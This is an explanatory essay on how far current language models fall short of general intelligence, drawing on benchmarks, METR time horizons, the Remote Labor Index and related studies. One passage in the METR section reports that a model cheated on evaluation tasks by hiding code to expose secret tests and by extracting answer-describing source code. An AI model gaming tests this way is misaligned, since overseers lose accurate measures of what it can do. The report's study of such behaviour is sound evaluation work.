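Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The researchers call this result tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid revealing information about individuals.

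The failure concerns how a model stores facts, because a model can easily reverse a fact it reads in its prompt. People also find some things harder to recall in reverse, such as the alphabet, but a person who had read 30 versions of the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne would probably recall something about him on hearing his name.

Later experiments traced the problem to word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models had learned inverse relations, such as parent and child, and that accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical once the training data contained both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's score on reversed facts from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data.

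A model that passes after such training may still not have learned a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with several of the proposed fixes and found evidence that they stored the two directions as separate entries. As of 2026, ordinary training still produces the reversal curse in small models. In the leading systems, training on text that has both orders or searching the web can hide it. The curse is therefore a minor nuisance to users, but it is evidence against the models by Chollet's standard, because they need more examples than a person to learn the same thing.

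### What people find easy

Teachers put easy questions at the start of a test because a pupil who fails those will usually fail the harder ones too. We can rely on this pattern with language models only if the same questions are easy for them.

Language models' errors differ somewhat from people's. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that when sentence types were ranked by difficulty, the order for larger models was closer to the order for people. The main difference was in garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat," which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. Relative to the other sentence types, these were harder for the models than for people.

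The mismatch is larger in some spelling puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people easily found words such as "data" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92% of the time even though the words were clearly in their vocabulary.

Models can also solve problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. The researchers looked for a single cause but found none. They thought the model was simply better at thinking of candidate words and choosing among them.

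A mismatch can still occur in a model from 2026, and a model's best and worst results are a weaker guide to its other abilities than a person's would be.

### Confident mistakes

An error does less harm if the person making it sounds unsure. Language models often state invented facts in the same tone as true ones. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. OpenAI's disputed figures for Astra, 2.0% and 4.2%, suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

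Pretraining gives one reason to expect language models to produce specific wrong answers when they don't know the right one. Berglund and colleagues point out that developers train the models to predict what people would write, not what is true. Someone who writes "She was born on" nearly always follows it with a date. A model that doesn't know the date will therefore still give a high probability to dates in general, and its most probable continuation is a specific wrong date.

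Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of marking tests discourages this. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so admitting ignorance is better. A developer who wants the highest score on the usual tests therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses. Students guess in exams for the same reason, but most don't guess when a friend asks for directions.

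Models' own difficulty ratings are also an unreliable warning of error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam with and without a misleading detail in each problem. The detail lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points on problems a model solved at least half the time without it. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. The ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise barely matched the models' success. The misleading detail did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy.

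### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted his car washed, and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich put the question to many more models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test run for Opper, a company that sells access to models. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. When he repeated the question ten times, only five models chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 chose driving seven times, and the newer GPT-5.2 never did. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving on the first attempt, but its only reason was that walking burns calories and producing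 food causes pollution. In all ten repeats, its answers gave the same reason but chose walking.

People also make this mistake, though much less often than the models did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, only 71.5% chose driving, and some of the others probably clicked without thinking. The models chose driving in only 106 of 530 repeated runs, or 20%.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because a model that always recommends driving would pass. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. If you are going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, you can walk. They measured how often each model obeyed the requirement when it applied, then subtracted how often it did so when it didn't:

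| | Obeyed when it applied | Obeyed when it didn't | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models tested did worse than people, but several were fairly close. The human score is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same people's answers to select the questions.

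A further experiment by Li and colleagues shows how the mistake arises. They varied the distance and recorded the probabilities that seven models with public weights gave to walking and driving. Someone who understood the question would ignore the distance, but the models' preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, along nearly the same curve for a car wash as for a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving, and six of the models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

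All of these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the results don't show how Astra would answer. The original question is also now famous, and newer models may have learned its answer without getting better at noticing hidden requirements.

### Mistakes that people share

People also reason badly when a problem's content distracts them from its logic. Psychologists have found that someone who correctly applies a rule of the form "if P, then Q" in one setting may fail to apply it in another, which is called a content effect. GPT-4 showed a content effect when it did worse on logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense.

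Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for such effects in everyday situations. In one question, a bowl of soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup will get colder, but both people and models often answered that it would get warmer. They rarely made a mistake when the soup was on the stove. People and models were also better at judging whether Ali was north or south of a city than of a painting, although the reasoning is the same.

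The 142 participants averaged only 71% accuracy. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when the same question came up again, and some defended them, so the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. Across question types, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the results of Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google.

More capable models made errors that were less like people's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but their answers were worse than those of less capable models at predicting which items people would miss. A model's errors can therefore differ from people's partly because it avoids mistakes that people make.

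Studdiford and Lupyan also altered the activity of individual neurons in language models. They found that neurons sensitive to a problem's content did more to make the models' answers humanlike than neurons sensitive to its abstract structure. They conclude that people, too, rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. This is plausible, but they couldn't do the same experiment on people, and similar mistakes don't prove that two systems work the same way.

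The best-known evidence that language models resemble people is a 2025 Turing test in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the model from a person would have picked it only about half the time, so the test measured how well the model's conversation matched their idea of a person. It didn't show that the model conversed or made mistakes as people do.

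A judge in a short conversation will see an unhumanlike error only if they ask a question that triggers it. Suppose a judge who thinks there is a 50% chance of talking to a machine asks the car wash question. In Wunderlich's data, models chose walking 80% of the time and people 28.5%, so an answer of walking would raise the probability of a machine to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.285), or about 74%. The question would barely help the judge identify GPT-5, which was wrong about as often as people.

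### Does "unhumanlike" mean "not general"?

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. This distinction is a reason for caution when critics infer from a strange error, as they sometimes do, that a model has no general ability and only imitates it. Studdiford and Lupyan cite a 2020 overview of this debate by Firestone, and mention that a person may have an abstract ability but express it only in some cases. For example, people who can correctly explain what an even number is sometimes classify 798 as odd, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept.

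The same may be true of some failures by language models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests included numbers that invited a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and declined in only 54.8% of cases. The researchers had selected requests that another model failed, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably much lower. When asked about the same facts without the misleading request, the models that had failed often answered correctly. Some had identified the problem while answering the original request. GLM-5.1 continued with the plan in 86% of the cases in which it did so.

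The researchers describe this as a failure to use knowledge that the models have, and report that simple changes to the prompt mostly fixed it. Their description seems right for many of the items, but the fix is doubtful. Every request in their test was impossible, so a prompt that only made a model more likely to object to any request would raise its score. Li and colleagues used their pairs to check for this, and found that a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement made it no better at telling when the requirement applied.

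When a model fails a task, its defenders may claim that it has the ability but failed to show it. A good test of this claim is to remove an irrelevant obstacle from the task, then change the facts so that the opposite answer is correct. If the model gets both versions right, it probably had the ability. Without such a test, defenders could excuse every failure this way, and critics could dismiss every success as a trick.

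Defenders of the models also accuse critics of anthropocentric bias, or treating the human way of solving a problem as the only intelligent one. McCoy and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should treat language models as a distinct kind of system. They compare the models' errors to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to walking upright with a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Any system shaped by evolution or training will have weaknesses that reflect its history.

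However, they warn that tests made for people tend to reveal the strengths that models share with us and miss the weaknesses peculiar to models. Anthropocentric bias is therefore also a reason to distrust a model's high score on a law exam.

Mitchell and Krakauer allowed that models might have a nonhuman form of understanding, which would be one of several "species in a larger zoo of related concepts". They expected models to do best on problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where there is little knowledge to draw on but causes and effects are clear. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 don't fit that division well, unless Astra had practised many similar games. But the idea that there are several forms of understanding is reasonable, and it means that a strange error alone doesn't refute the claim of partial generality.

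Errors like these weaken the claim that AGI has arrived more than the claim that models are an early sign of it. Under the stricter definitions of AGI, failing at something most adults can do counts against the claim that it has arrived, whether or not the failure has a humanlike cause. How strange an error is matters less than whether it is common, how basic the missing ability is, and whether the next model still makes it.

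Users can also reply that they don't care why an error occurs if they can't predict it. Suppose a system does 1,000 tasks and gets 50 wrong, and an employee has time to check 100. If 40 of the errors are among the 100 tasks that look hardest, checking those leaves 10 errors in the other 900, or about 1%. If the errors are spread evenly, checking 100 tasks finds only about five and leaves 45, or 5%, so the system is much less useful even though its accuracy is the same.

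Small changes in a request can also make errors hard to predict. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter reliability score. On instructions about an answer's word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% under the stricter score, and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83% to 40%.

Because a model's errors differ from human errors, it can be a better second reader than another person of the same accuracy. In the earlier example, two people who each get 80 of 100 questions right would both be wrong on about nine, while a person and a machine with unrelated errors would both be wrong on only four. This only helps if someone can find out which of the two is right when they disagree, and the economics exam suggests that the model's confidence is a poor guide.

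## Long tasks and paid work

Most questions in the tests described so far would take a person only minutes to answer. A task in a paid job can take days, and an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. A system could therefore do very well on exams and still do paid work badly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon isn't how long the model itself can work. Models are usually several times faster than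 people on the tasks they complete.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple curve of this kind is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task.

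| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about six times in 29 months, or about once every five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. This trend is some of the best evidence for the forerunner claim because it covers several generations of models and is measured in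 human working time, which is meaningful outside the test.

The individual figures are rough. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes with its first set of tasks and more than an hour longer with its second. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then.

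Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same basic harness. In one task it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that software can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) covers other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in these domains but very different horizons, and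 it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only 4 hours. If the simple curve above held, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

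### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

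Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and a second gets it right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake fails the job. The second model would score only 0.9 points higher on a test of single steps, but it would have a 50% chance of completing a job of about 693 steps, compared with about 69 for the first. A small gain in reliability could therefore explain a large gain in time horizon, without any new ability.

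The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, which is often false. A programmer whose program crashes can fix it and still finish the job. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them would do about as well as one that makes errors on 0.1%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

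The assumption of independence is also doubtful. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Many of its failures therefore happened because the task required something GPT-5 couldn't do, so trying again would not have helped.

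### The Remote Labor Index

Automatically scored software tasks are a small part of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) presents a broader test made from real freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animations, audio editing, data analysis and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

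The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus, the best at the launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
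| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's score is slightly below the 16.1% that The Decoder first reported. The ranking does not include GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better. With so few successes, the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be luck, but the rise from 6 projects to 38 is too large to be luck.

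Part of that rise came from a better setup. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. For the three newest models, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 otherwise had much the same setup, so the difference between their results is stronger evidence of a better model.

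If each of Fable 5's attempts had cost the full $150, and 15.8% were acceptable, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer's price. The client would also have had to pay someone to find the acceptable ones.

Flaws in the agents' work are hard to find, even for an AI. The researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older agents. It then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the projects acceptably, nearly three times the rate that human evaluators found. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for determining how much work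 they can do.

Poor quality was the most common problem in earlier agents' failed projects, affecting 45.6% of them. In 35.7%, something was missing, such as the end of a video. In 14.8%, the parts didn't match, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next. A freelancer who can model a house would rarely make that last mistake, so it fits Mitchell and Krakauer's description of unhumanlike errors.

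The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time for a project increased, so errors did not simply accumulate with length. The agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Because the type of work mattered more than its length, the Center for AI Safety does not calculate a time horizon for these projects. METR's time horizons summarize progress in software well, but they are a poor basis for predicting when AI will be able to do an illustrator's work.

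### Work inside AI companies

Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. By his account, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. The 16-minute figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear tasks and broken tools.

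Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's times are for people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three or four times, which messier instructions and vaguer standards of success could plausibly explain. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over. If they give better models harder work, the success rate may stay the same even as the models improve. Naam's figures are still a useful correction for anyone who takes a 16-hour horizon to mean two days of an employee's work.

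A METR study of Anthropic points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its best guess for AI's share was about 80%, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

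Employees who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with progress that was only twice as fast, unless they overestimated the benefit or the extra work did little to improve the models. The polls were informal, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

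Even if METR is right, people still directed the research and mostly used the models as assistants. The study is evidence that AI can be very useful to skilled people who choose its tasks and check its work, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the same models would do a researcher's job on their own.

A model can also be more capable, and score higher on tests, without being more useful at work. In *AI #197*, a newsletter on AI, Zvi judged that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. That is one user's impression.

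### New mathematics

The most impressive successes outside tests are in research mathematics. OpenAI says Astra helped solve long-standing problems before its launch. Rodriguez mentions a problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years until AI helped. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company that announced it.

A correct proof can be less original than it looks, for instance if it combines steps that specialists already knew. In *「超知能」近づく？*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that when experts examined the mathematical results that AI companies promoted in the summer of 2026, the results turned out to be less novel than they had seemed. Both are long-standing critics of the industry, but specialists can test their objection by comparing a proof with earlier work. To judge what the model contributed, specialists would also need to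 know which ideas came from the people working with it, how many attempts failed, and who selected the problem.

The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis need the same scrutiny. A company's announcement doesn't verify a proof, and even a computer check may confirm a different result if the theorem was translated wrongly into a formal statement.

Mathematics also suits training by reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this kind of training is harder to use where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A breakthrough in mathematics is therefore limited evidence that a model can do a job with no answer key.

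### Tasks that need judgement

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

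These results cover two tasks, and people can disagree about what is useful. But the results fit the view that models are better at producing an answer than at deciding which question is worth asking. Roitblat had also named choosing the question as a human contribution. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the result did not surprise him and that researchers needed to do much more work on such tasks.

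Models also score low on a broader set of professional tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, agents had up to eight hours per task and worked in realistic settings. In finance, for example, they had to search thousands of files for the information they needed. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and every model scored zero in law. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, although it had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

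Some of those failures were refusals. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra came first when the testers left those fields out. Filters can't explain the zeros in law. Those may reflect a lack of ability, very strict marking or both, since work that meets most of a task's many requirements can still get no credit. The 14 companies that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit if models appear to need more training.

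### Learning on the job

People who doubt that AGI has arrived often say that models can't learn from experience after training, have no lasting memory and perform inconsistently. The first two are easy to confuse, but lasting memory lets an assistant recall that a client dislikes serif fonts, while learning from experience makes it a better designer after fifty projects.

Neither METR's software tasks nor the Remote Labor Index measures these abilities. Both consist of self-contained jobs, so a model that forgets everything afterwards loses no points. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require direct contact with a client or whose results take a long time to judge, and experience and memory would help most on those projects. METR's comparison with a new hire is apt because a model whose internal numbers stay fixed starts each job much as it started the last, while a person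 stops being a new hire after a few months.

Developers can compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by letting an agent keep notes and read them before the next job. This works well for facts and explicit instructions. It may also teach a skill, since GPT-4 became far better at adding in base 9 after reading 16 worked examples. But someone has to decide what to write down, the notes take up limited space in the prompt, and experienced workers often can't put what they have learned into words. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage no longer describes whole systems that keep such notes, but the notes don't show that the underlying model has learned anything.

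GPT-5's results on METR's tasks show that a model can always succeed or always fail at one task and be unpredictable on another of similar length. An overall success rate doesn't distinguish work that a model always fails at from work that it fails at occasionally. The difference matters to an employer, who can give the first kind of work to someone else.

A better test of learning would give agents twenty projects for the same client, with comments after each, and have evaluators compare the last project with the first. Freelancers would do the same projects, and a second group of agents would start each project with no memory of the earlier ones. If the first group improved and the second did not, the agents would have learned from experience, whether they stored what they learned in notes or in the network's weights. If freelancers improved much more, the difference would measure how far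 the agents still fell short of people at learning a job.
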